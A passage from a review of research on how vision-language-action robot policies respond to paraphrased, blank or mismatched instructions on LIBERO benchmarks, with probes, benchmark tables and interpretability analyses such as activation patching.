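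**Object names.** Changing an object's name lowered success more than changing how the action was expressed. Averaged over the policies, success was 90.8% when the only change was an adverb such as "carefully" and 71.8% when the only change was a common synonym for an object, such as "range" for "stove". For individual policies, success was 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points lower on paraphrases that replaced an object's name than on those that kept it. LIBERO-Goal uses only one name for each object, so fine-tuning on it gives a policy no examples of "range" and "stove" meaning the same thing.

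Indirect wording also lowered success. With the original action wording, average success was 82.7%, which includes instructions with changed object names. It fell to between 66% and 70% when individual action words changed, to around 60% when the sentence was restructured, and to about 48% for questions and hints. Success was lowest, at 30.4%, when a hint was combined with a common synonym for the object.

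Some of these failures reflect unclear requests more than a weakness in the robot. A person might take the hint "The storage unit's middle compartment is currently shut" as a request to open the drawer, but it could also be a plain statement. "Vessel" and "container" are vague names for a bowl when the scene also has a wine bottle. The drop in success when "stove" is changed to "range" is easier to interpret, because the command is still direct.

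When the robots failed, they usually followed a different path rather than fumbling the correct movement. For each task and policy, Kim and colleagues averaged the gripper's path over successful rollouts, then measured how far each failed path was from that average, allowing for differences in speed. A failure counts as a different path if it lies further from the average than the most distant success. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures met this test, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the policies had misidentified the task. However, the measure uses only the gripper's position, so a robot that hovered without settling on any task would probably count too.

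**Weighting by difficulty.** A plain success rate gives a policy the same credit for coping with "carefully" as for coping with a heavily reworded request. Kim and colleagues therefore also compute a distance between the original and the paraphrase:

$$PD = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_K+S_T)$$

$S_K$ is the average similarity between each content word in the original and the most similar word in the paraphrase. $S_T$ compares the grammatical structure of the two sentences. For "turn on the range", $S_K$ is 0.66 and $S_T$ is 0.62, so the distance is 0.36. The PRIDE score gives each success credit equal to the paraphrase's distance and gives failures no credit. π0.5 earns 65.4% of the available credit, compared with a success rate of 71.4%. VLA-Adapter has a success rate of 46.3% but earns only 36.1% of the credit, because a larger share of its successes were on easy paraphrases.

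### Why do two tests of OpenVLA-OFT disagree?

On LIBERO-Goal, rewording lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 33.2 points in LIBERO-Para but only 10.4 points in the test by Li and colleagues. The main difference between the tests is that Li and colleagues kept the object references intact, while about half of the LIBERO-Para sentences replace at least one object's name.

The LIBERO-Para results support this explanation. The version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned only on Goal scores 48.3 points higher when paraphrases keep the object names than when they replace them. Given the number of paraphrases in each group, its overall success rate of 64.7% implies roughly 90% with the names kept and 42% with them replaced. Rewording that keeps the names therefore lowers success by about 8 points, close to the 10.4 that Li and colleagues measured. The comparison is approximate because LIBERO-Para also includes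 questions and hints.

If users in a kitchen always call the stove a stove, OpenVLA-OFT will follow most of their rewordings. If they call it a range or a cooktop, it will probably fail more often than it succeeds. The original OpenVLA is fragile in either case, as it lost 36.8 points on LIBERO-Goal even in the test that kept the object references.

### Do the same policies come out on top?

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released systems on standard LIBERO and on LIBERO-Para, with three complete runs of each. Two of the six are world-action models, which also learn from predicting video. Average success ranged only from 96.5% to 98.1% on standard LIBERO, but on LIBERO-Para it ranged from 51.2% for FastWAM, a world-action model, to 82.2% for UnifoLM-VLA-0. Two of the policies had also been tested in the original LIBERO-Para study, with nearly the same scores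 (71.3% against 71.4% for π0.5, and 75.7% against 76.0% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0).

The upper end of that range is less reliable than the lower end. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their entries close enough to the official procedure for strict comparison, and UnifoLM-VLA-0 is not one of them. Those three range from 51.2% to 74.3%, which is still a much wider spread than on the standard test.

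Wang and colleagues also measured how well the systems handle visual and physical changes, such as a different camera angle, lighting or layout. π0.5 came first on that test but fourth on paraphrases. UnifoLM-VLA-0 came third on the visual test and first on paraphrases, while FastWAM came last on both. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship. Six systems are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, but these results do show that a good visual score doesn't guarantee tolerance of rewording.

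Even two tests of language can rank policies differently. LIBERO-Plus, which supplied the visual changes, also has a set of reworded instructions. The six systems averaged 84.3% on these and 70.9% on LIBERO-Para, and one system, Cosmos Policy, ranked second on LIBERO-Plus but fifth on LIBERO-Para. Such tests vary a good deal in how they reword instructions. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the LIBERO-PRO benchmark may only swap "pick up" for "grab", while LIBERO-Plus may describe a plate as a flat surface for holding food.

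Test procedure also affects the results. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports one of the smallest losses so far, 10.3 points, for its own 0.25-billion-parameter policy, which succeeds on 81.1% of LIBERO-Para. However, it ran each paraphrase once instead of five times and took the competing policies' scores from earlier papers. Such comparisons can mislead. SmolVLA, another small policy, scored 92% on a set of LIBERO-Goal rollouts under one research group's procedure and 83% under CoBoVLA's, even though both procedures started from the same initial states.

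## Does a policy that tolerates rewording still read its instruction?

A policy can keep its success rate under rewording either because it uses the instruction's meaning or because it ignores the instruction. Suppose a robot puts the bowl on the stove whether the instruction contains the word "stove" or "range". The policy may treat the two words as synonyms, or it may have learned that the bowl always goes on the stove in this scene. In the second case, it would do the same if someone asked for the bowl on the plate or typed nothing at all. A paraphrase test cannot distinguish these policies. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change the text so that a policy that uses it would act differently.

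### Blank instructions in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change, six of them visual or physical. For the seventh, a language model rewrote the instructions by adding irrelevant conversation, replacing object names with everyday descriptions, or making the request less direct, as in "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove". This rewriting lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points.

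To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. On LIBERO-Object, its success rate hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene and changed the success condition to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the robot carried out the old task. When they asked for the butter, for example, it still put the alphabet soup in the basket. They concluded that these policies behave like "vision-action" models and tend to ignore language completely.

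Their own results don't support such a broad conclusion. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Object but only 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal, where it scores 97.9% with the training instructions. Rewording could not have lowered the score of a policy that ignored the text. The benchmark probably overstates the drop somewhat, because it leaves out many of the tasks that most policies solved. LIBERO-Goal was also the worst suite for seven of the ten policies. Fei and colleagues write that the empty instruction caused significant degradation only on LIBERO-Long. That is hard to reconcile with the design of LIBERO-Goal, where the image does not identify the task.

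The mix of suites also affects what a single LIBERO-Plus language score shows. Of the benchmark's 1,537 language tasks, 410 come from Goal. If those are spread evenly over Goal's ten tasks, a policy that ignored the text but made no other mistakes could complete about one in ten of them and would score about 76% overall. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 91.2%, so it must use the text on Goal. But that average doesn't show whether it uses the text on Object, where a policy can get nearly everything right without the text.

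### Did rewording cause a collapse in LIBERO-PRO?

Later papers disagree about what *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that performance collapses under minimal rewording, while *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites it as evidence that trajectories stay identical even when the instruction is meaningless.

Zhou and colleagues ran two language tests, with 50 rollouts per task. The first reworded the instruction but kept the task, for example by replacing "pick up" with "grab". The second changed the task to one with a different object or action and a different success condition, using only objects and actions from the training set. Each cell below gives the success rates, in percent, for the original instruction, the reworded instruction and the changed task, in that order.

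| Suite | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98 / 97 / 0 | 97 / 97 / 0 | 98 / 97 / 1 |
| Object | 99 / 98 / 0 | 98 / 97 / 0 | 98 / 96 / 1 |
| Goal | 98 / 98 / 0 | 92 / 93 / 0 | 97 / 97 / 2 |
| Long | 94 / 96 / 0 | 82 / 82 / 0 | 93 / 93 / 1 |

These averages come from the task-by-task results, because the printed average for π0 on reworded Object tasks (90%) does not match its ten rows (97%). Rewording lowered no average by more than 2 points. The collapse happened when the researchers changed the task itself or moved the objects. The confusion probably started with the paper's introduction, where Zhou and colleagues write, contrary to their own tables, that the policies cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions.

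The tables are still weak evidence that these policies cope with rewording in general, because the rewordings were mild. The OpenVLA column may also describe a different policy, OpenVLA-OFT. Its scores with the original instructions are 94% to 99%, which is close to the scores of OpenVLA-OFT and far above the 54% to 88% that other researchers measured for OpenVLA. If Zhou and colleagues did run OpenVLA-OFT, that would help explain why they saw no sign of the 38-point loss that Li and colleagues measured for the original OpenVLA on Spatial. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* reports a later run of the rewording test in which OpenVLA-OFT scored 74.4% and eight other policies scored between 53.6% and 97.0%, so the near-perfect scores do not hold everywhere.

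There is less evidence for the claim about meaningless text. Zhou and colleagues replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot went through the same movements. They illustrate this with one task from LIBERO-Object and do not report success rates for meaningless text across the suites.

### Giving the policy another task's instruction

A blank or nonsensical instruction is unlike anything in the training data. If the robot carries on as usual, the policy may ignore all text, or it may use text normally and fall back on a default behavior when the text is unusable. Changing both the task and its success condition can also give a misleading result, because a policy could respond to the new request and still fail if it never learned the new movement.

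Li and colleagues avoid both problems with a wrong-instruction probe:

1. They run a task with its own training instruction and record the success rate.
2. They restore the same starting positions and give the policy the training instruction of another task in the suite, five places away in the list of ten.
3. They score the new rollouts against the original task.

The wrong instruction is fluent, and the policy has seen it in training. A success in step 3 means that the policy completed the original task although nobody asked for it. If $C$ is the success rate with the correct instruction and $W$ the rate with the wrong one, the language share is

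$$\text{share}=\frac{C-W}{C}$$

This is the fraction of the policy's success that disappears with the wrong instruction. The original OpenVLA scored 85.6% on LIBERO-Spatial with the correct instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one:

$$\frac{85.6-2.4}{85.6}\approx 0.97$$

About 97% of its success on Spatial therefore depended on the instruction. Here are some of the shares, next to the paraphrase costs for the same policies:

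| Policy | Suite | Language share (%) | Paraphrase cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 97 | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 100 | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 2 | not measurable |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100 | −10.4 |
| π0.5 | Object | 67 | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 100 | −7.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT's share is 2% on one suite and 100% on another because the suites are built differently. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own scene and a fixed target, so the image is enough to identify the task. When Li and colleagues named the wrong object, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the original one 96% of the time. In LIBERO-Goal, the ten tasks can be told apart only by the instruction, and all three policies scored 0 when given the wrong instruction.

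OpenVLA-OFT's result on the Spatial suite falls in between. The layout differs from task to task, and the policy chose the correct bowl of the two 74% of the time when given the wrong instruction. "VLA policies ignore language" can therefore be true of the same model on one suite and false on another.

The share also depends on the policy. The original OpenVLA has a share of at least 97% on every suite, so it relies on the instruction even where the scene would be enough. π0.5 has shares of 27% on Spatial and 39% on Long. The Long figure needs a different interpretation because the wrong instruction there asks for something impossible in the scene. It reflects how the policy handles a request it cannot carry out, rather than how it responds when directed to another feasible task.

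### How the share limits the cost of a paraphrase

A policy that does not need its instruction has little to lose when someone rewords it. Let $P$ be the success rate with a paraphrase. If the paraphrase does no more harm than another task's instruction, then $P \ge W$, and so

$$C-P\ \le\ C-W\ =\ \text{share}\times C$$

OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on about 98% of LIBERO-Object rollouts with a share of 2%, so a paraphrase can lower its success rate by only about 2 points. Its stability on that suite is therefore almost no evidence that it handles any synonyms correctly.

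A policy can depend heavily on its instruction and still lose little success when the instruction is reworded. On Goal, all of the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 depends on the instruction, yet the rewordings by Li and colleagues removed only 10% and 7% of it, compared with 48% for the original OpenVLA. On Object, π0.5 depends on the instruction for two-thirds of its success and lost nothing measurable. Goal is therefore the suite where tolerance of rewording is evidence that a policy still reads its instruction, since it has to use the text there to succeed. Even on Goal, the test covers only rewordings that keep the object names.

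### Several tasks in one layout

Hou and Zhao instead made the scene less informative by writing several tasks for the same starting layout. A policy that ignores the instruction will do the same thing in every task, so its average success over $k$ tasks can be at most $1/k$, or 20% for five tasks.

π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the 40 original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% on 59 new tasks written for existing LIBERO scenes. Each task was run 20 times, and every new task was checked in the simulator to confirm that it was physically possible.

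| What changed in the instruction | New tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 38 | 29.3 |
| Destination | 13 | 0.0 |
| Phrase that singles out one of several similar objects | 5 | 11.0 |
| Drawer action | 3 | 31.7 |

π0.5 must have used the destination word in the tests reported by Zhou and colleagues, because from the same starting scene it put the bowl on the plate in 90% of rollouts and on the stove in 98% when told to. Training covered both of those tasks, whereas LangGap asks for combinations that the policy has never practised. Hou and Zhao infer from the 0% that π0.5 ignores the destination more than any other part of the instruction, but its low scores may reflect an inability to carry out new combinations as well as a failure to use the words. The scores do show that π0.5 often cannot act on a clear request if the scene is familiar and the task is not, although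 success on the tasks with a new object ranged from 0% to 80%.

### Random nouns and random sentences

Text can also disturb a robot without directing it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. It kept the scene fixed and scored every rollout on the original task. One condition replaced all the object names in the instruction with random nouns, and another replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. Each cell gives the success rates in per cent for the original instruction, random nouns and an unrelated sentence.

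| Suite | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |

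Outside Goal, replacing object names with random nouns lowered the success rates of π0.5 and GR00T by at most 7 points. All four policies lost more on Goal, as expected, but π0.5 surprisingly still completed 81.5% of Goal rollouts without any of the correct object names. The remaining words probably helped, since some of them identify the task. For example, only one of the ten Goal instructions begins with "push", and only one with "turn on". A policy can therefore depend entirely on its instruction while using only part of it.

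Random sentences lowered success far more. On Goal, success fell to between 4.0% and 12.0%, about what a policy would achieve by guessing among ten tasks. Success also fell on the other suites, including Object, where the image is enough to identify the task. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, random sentences lowered the four policies' success by between 21 and 53 points.

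So the policies do react to the text on Object, but they don't follow it very often. When Jiang and colleagues asked for another visible and reachable object there, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of rollouts and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%.

The same thing happened on real robots. In six physical scenes, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and for the requested one in 10.8%. For GR00T, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* includes a test on a real xArm7 whose policy had learned to pick up a green mug. The arm still reached for the green mug 90% of the time when the instruction specified the pink one.

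### What the probe can miss

The random sentences also help show how the language share can mislead. A fluent wrong instruction removes the correct information, but it can also send the robot to do something else. Li and colleagues therefore treat the share as an upper bound on how much of the success requires the instruction. On Goal, π0.5 scored 0 with another task's instruction but 11.7% with an unrelated sentence in the test by Jiang and colleagues. Using the unrelated sentence as $W$ lowers the share from 100% to 88%, so the policy clearly relies on the text either way.

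On Object, the choice of wrong instruction may matter more. The 67% share that Li and colleagues found for π0.5 implies it completed the original task in about a third of rollouts with the wrong instruction. When Jiang and colleagues asked for another object in the same scene, π0.5 still completed the original task 69.5% of the time, which would give a share of only about 29%. The two groups may have used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5, and their wrong instructions differed, so a share is best read alongside the policy version and instructions used to measure it.

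Unusual text can also exceed the limit on how much harm a paraphrase does. That limit assumes that a paraphrase does no more harm than a fluent instruction for another task, which seems reasonable for ordinary rewording. But on Object, GR00T completed the original task 90.9% of the time when the instruction named another object, and only 52.8% of the time when it was a random sentence. The other three policies also did worse with the random sentence. A low language share therefore protects well against synonyms, but an attacker who can choose stranger text could still make the robot fail.

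## Why can one word change the predicted actions?

One word can change a robot's movements partly because training data rarely include two wordings of the same request. A policy can reach a low training loss by linking each exact sentence to one behaviour, and an unfamiliar word can break that link even if the instruction's meaning is unchanged. It is less clear what goes wrong inside the network. In some experiments the network still represents the right task but produces the wrong movement, while a trace of one misspelled command suggests that the problem is in how the network represents the misspelled word. A small change in one action can then grow over the rest of the rollout.

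### One sentence for each task

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks with one training instruction each. To imitate the demonstrations, a policy has to distinguish the ten instructions, but it doesn't have to learn what "stove" means. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" differ only in their last word, so the policy can learn to associate each word with different movements. The instruction then works like a task number, and the training data don't determine what the robot should do when "range" replaces "stove".

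The underlying vision-language model was probably trained on web text that uses "range" and "stove" for the same appliance, but the policy may never learn to use that knowledge during fine-tuning.

Hou and Zhao cite an audit which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA datasets are unique. The audit, *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026), divided the number of different sentences in each dataset by the total number of instructions.

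| Dataset | Instructions counted | Different sentences | Share (%) | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02 | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2 | 74 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4 | 1,189 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.72 | 79 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.81 | 928 |

In ALFRED, a dataset of household instructions that puts more emphasis on language, the share is about 80%.

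A low percentage mostly means that many demonstrations carry the same label, as Wanna and colleagues explain. LIBERO has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, so even if every task had its own sentence, the number of distinct sentences would be only 130 / 6,500, or 2%, of the number of demonstrations.

For the larger datasets, the audit also seems to count an instruction again at every time step. RT-1 and Language Table belong to Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole collection at over one million episodes, yet the audit lists 7.0 million instructions for Language Table alone. The audit's percentages would be higher if it counted each episode once.

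The numbers of different sentences and words don't have this problem, and some are very small. The instructions in RT-1 use only 49 different words, which do not include "stove", "plate" or "put". Some words also appear only in fixed combinations. In RT-1, the robot often picks up a banana but is never told to move one, so a policy could choose the right action from "banana" without using the verb.

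Wanna and colleagues suggest that repetition encourages memorisation, as it does in language models. But they analysed only text and trained no policies, so they did not test whether more varied instructions would make a robot less sensitive to wording.

### When the scene gives the task away

A policy can also learn to choose actions without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, where a policy bases its actions on something irrelevant to the task, such as the camera angle, because it happened to coincide with the right action in training.

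They showed this with π0 on a real robot. In the fine-tuning data, one instruction always came with viewpoint A and another with viewpoint B. When they gave the robot the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. In simulation, they asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the RT-1 part of the data.

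To explain how such links arise, Xing and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of smaller datasets. Let $u$ be something that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ something that should not, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between the two with normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. The result is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the instruction and 1 if each determines the other. For an equal mixture of two datasets that share no instructions and no viewpoints, it simplifies to

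$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of the instructions and viewpoints within each dataset. If each dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. Sharing viewpoints between the datasets weakens it further, because the camera angle then says less about which dataset an episode came from.

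The formula assumes that instructions and viewpoints vary independently within each dataset. Real data don't fit this assumption as neatly. In LIBERO-Object, the link between scene and instruction is nearly perfect, since each of the ten scenes goes with one instruction. In controlled tests on LIBERO-Spatial, Xing and colleagues paired each range of camera angles with its own set of object positions, then tested the policy on swapped combinations. They conclude that too little variety within datasets and too little overlap between them both contribute to shortcuts.

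This does not explain why policies would favour the image over the text when either would identify the task. Xing and colleagues suggest that neural networks first learn whatever varies most. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ much more between datasets than instructions do. Their mathematical support comes from linear models, so the idea remains a hypothesis for VLA policies.

Researchers have found some evidence of the same shift inside fine-tuned policies. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's vectors for instruction words grouped by the object named in the instruction before fine-tuning on LIBERO, but that those in the middle layers mostly grouped by scene afterwards. A separate statistical analysis found a similar shift in GR00T N1.7, although neither result shows that the shift causes robots to pick up the wrong object.

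Shortcut learning explains why a policy may ignore its instruction on suites such as LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Goal, where the policy has to use the instruction, sensitivity to synonyms more likely comes from training on only one sentence per task.

### Is the meaning lost or misused?

Suppose a robot can put the bowl on the stove but fails when the instruction says "range" instead of "stove". The language layers may have failed to connect the two words and so lost the information about the destination. Or they may have connected the words but produced slightly different vectors for the new sentence, and the part of the network that generates actions has only learned to handle the vectors from training.

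Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue for the latter explanation. They used LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, and ran what one can call a nearest-task test:

1. Give the policy an image and a paraphrase, and record the action chunk.
2. Give it the same image with each of the ten training instructions, and record those ten chunks.
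3. Check whether the paraphrase's chunk is closest to the chunk for the correct task.

Before comparing the chunks, they subtract an average action and scale each result to the same length. The test therefore compares the patterns of movement and ignores their size. Random choice would be correct 10% of the time. The last column shows the success rates that Yin and Zhang measured for the same policies on LIBERO-Para.

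| Policy | Closest to the correct task (%) | Success with paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.1 | 73.6 |
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5 | 46.8 |
| SmolVLA | 51.6 | 4.5 |

All three policies did far better than chance, so their predicted actions usually still reflect the task when the instruction is paraphrased. But VLA-Adapter's predicted action chunk was closest to a wrong task about a third of the time, and SmolVLA's almost half the time. The test can't show what went wrong in those cases. A chunk can also be closer to the correct task than to the other nine and still be too inaccurate to complete it, which may be why SmolVLA almost never succeeds.

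These results are hard to reconcile with the LIBERO-Para study's conclusion that most failures happen because the policy misidentifies the task. In that study, about 26% of π0.5's rollouts with paraphrases failed on a very different path, yet in the nearest-task test only about 6% of its chunks were closest to a wrong task. The two groups may have tested different moments and different versions of π0.5. Many rollouts may also start roughly right and drift later, in which case a very different path doesn't show that the policy misidentified the task at the start.

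Yin and Zhang then tried to repair the failures inside VLA-Adapter. This policy combines a language model called Qwen, which fine-tuning barely changes, with a separate network that generates the actions. They ran a training instruction and its paraphrase under identical conditions. Just before the last block of the action network, they replaced Qwen's output for the paraphrase with its output for the training instruction and changed nothing else. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%.

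The swap shows that nearly all of the change in action at that point depends on Qwen's output. The paper describes the swap as causal proof that the task information survives Qwen and that the action network mishandles it. The swap doesn't prove that, because the replacement vectors came from the correct training instruction and could have repaired the actions even if the paraphrase's own vectors contained no trace of the task.

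Another experiment by Yin and Zhang is more convincing because it adds no information about the correct task. Using eight of the ten tasks, they found 32 directions, or fixed patterns across the numbers in a vector, along which Qwen's output for paraphrases consistently differed from its output for training instructions. They then deleted those patterns from Qwen's output on the remaining two tasks. The average difference between the actions for a paraphrase and for its training instruction fell from 0.436 to 0.228, and successes rose from 11 to 18 in 20 rollouts. Deleting 32 random directions instead gave an average difference of 0.439.

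The robot could succeed after this deletion, so the remaining vectors must have contained the information it needed. Part of the problem in VLA-Adapter therefore seems to be that unfamiliar wording causes a consistent shift, and the action network responds badly to it. However, 20 rollouts is a small sample, and the deletion removed only about half of the difference in actions.

The image also contributes to the policy's sensitivity to wording. Qwen receives a camera image along with the instruction, and the action network receives its own view of the scene. When Yin and Zhang gave Qwen the same dummy image throughout, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. They conclude that rewording does more harm when Qwen processes the changing image together with the text.

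Jiang and colleagues looked for surviving information more directly, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read something from a frozen network's internal vectors. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, even though the robots usually went for a different one. But the probes used the vectors of the instruction's own words, so if the instruction contains "milk", a probe can find the answer just by recognising that word. The result rules out a complete loss of the object's name, but does not show that the policy would treat "range" as another name for "stove".

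### Tracing a change through the layers

Researchers have also tried to find where in the network a change of wording starts to affect the action. Jiang and colleagues used an action readout, which applies the policy's output stage after every layer instead of only after the last, giving a provisional action at each point. π0.5 has 18 layers in its action generator and refines each chunk in ten steps, so there are 180 such points. At each one, they measured the mean squared difference between the provisional actions for the original instruction and an altered one, with the same image and starting noise.

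In all four policies tested, the provisional actions generally changed least when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, more when it named another visible object, and most when it was a random sentence. The differences generally grew towards the later refinement steps. The policies therefore responded to the text even on a LIBERO-Object task, where they usually carry on with the original target after the instruction changes.

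This evidence is limited, since it comes from one successful rollout per policy. The measure also gives the size of a change but not its direction, so a large value doesn't mean the arm moved towards the object in the new instruction.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each type of input contributes to the actions through attention. Instruction tokens accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO, and 9.7% on a real robot. They call this contribution weak, but an instruction usually has far fewer tokens than the images, so a quarter of the total may be large per token.

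Activation patching is a more direct way to find where a word has its effect. An experimenter runs the network once with the clean instruction and once with a corrupted one, and saves the internal vectors, called activations. They then repeat the corrupted run with the activation at one layer replaced by its clean version. If this changes the result a lot, the information at that layer matters.

This requires an extra run for every layer and position. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that estimates the effect from a gradient:

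$$\text{estimated effect}=(a^{\text{clean}}-a^{\text{corrupt}})\cdot\nabla_a M$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $M$ is the measured result and $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with $a$ in the corrupted run. Suppose the activation is a single number that is 2.0 in the clean run and 1.5 in the corrupted run, and $M$ rises by 0.4 per unit of activation. The estimated effect is (2.0 − 1.5) × 0.4 = 0.2. The estimate is exact only if $M$ changes at a constant rate between the two values.

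In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used both methods on the action generators of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using broader terms, reversing directions, naming absent objects, or replacing the instruction with an empty string. $M$ was the policy's error relative to the original demonstration.

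In the attribution patching results, reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest effect in the early layers of both GR00T and π0.5. Substituting a synonym, a broader term or the name of an absent object had a smaller effect. GR00T was more sensitive to changed nouns than to changed verbs, while π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in about the first ten of its 32 layers.

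The approximation was reliable for only one of the policies, GR00T, where the attribution estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of activation patching. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from no relationship, and the two methods disagreed about the sign of the effect of reversed directions. The attribution results for π0.5 are therefore a poor guide to which layers or kinds of words matter most.

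If an instruction changes from "left" to "right", a robot that obeys it should move differently. The measure still counts this as an error because it compares every action with the original demonstration, so the strong effect of reversed directions may partly reflect correct behaviour. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their results show that language influences the action, not that the policy interprets the instruction correctly.

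Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the correct action. Synonyms had little effect in the patching study, which seems to conflict with LIBERO-Para, where replacing an object's name with a common synonym led to many failures. The choice of tasks may explain much of this difference. LIBERO-Para uses LIBERO-Goal, where policies need the instruction, whereas the patching study uses LIBERO-Long, where π0.5 can often succeed without the right one. The patching study also averages over recorded demonstrations, so the robot is always in a position that a successful run would reach. A synonym can have a small effect at each of those steps, and the policy can still fail often when it controls the arm itself.

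Puthumanaillam and colleagues used activation patching to trace one adversarial edit through π0.5. The edit misspelled the destination, "stove", as "staove", which the tokeniser splits into pieces such as "st", "a", "o" and "ve". Keeping the image fixed, they replaced the activations of one token at one layer with those from the correctly spelled instruction, and measured the change in the first actions the robot would execute. They repeated this across tokens and layers and averaged over ten random seeds.

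Restoring the pieces of the misspelled word removed the policy's tendency to act as if the instruction named the attacker's destination. Restoring ordinary words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference. In this instruction, the effect therefore came from the representation of the destination word, not from a general disturbance of the sentence.

This fits the idea that a misspelled word can get the wrong meaning in the language layers. But like the swap in VLA-Adapter, the trace copies in activations from the correct sentence, so it cannot show whether the pieces of "staove" still contained usable information about the stove. The trace also covers only the first few actions of a single example, which was chosen because the misspelling redirected the robot.

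Neither explanation accounts for all of these results. In VLA-Adapter, at least some task information survives rewording but is then misused. In π0.5, one misspelling changes the action by changing the representation of the word itself. Synonyms and misspellings may cause failures in different ways, but no experiment here compares the two in the same policy.

### How a small change grows during a rollout

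All of these tests compare actions predicted from the same image. In a real rollout, the images are the same only at the first query, because each changed action also changes the next image.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far two rollouts can drift apart. They use it to compare an attacked rollout with one that reaches the attacker's goal, but the same reasoning applies to any edited instruction and its original. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the physical states of the two rollouts at query $k$. Both start from the same state, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the mismatch in actions, meaning the difference between what the policy does with the edited instruction and what it would have done with the original one in the same state. Then

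$$\delta_{k+1}\ \le\ \alpha\,\delta_k + L_u\,\varepsilon_k$$

The distance after the next query has two sources. The existing distance carries over, multiplied by at most $\alpha$, and the new mismatch adds at most $L_u$ times its own size. $L_u$ limits how strongly a difference in action affects the next state. The factor $\alpha$ is $L_s + L_u L_*$, where $L_s$ limits how much the physics can magnify an existing difference in state, and $L_*$ limits how strongly the original policy's actions respond to such a difference. Applying the inequality $K$ times gives the tracking bound:

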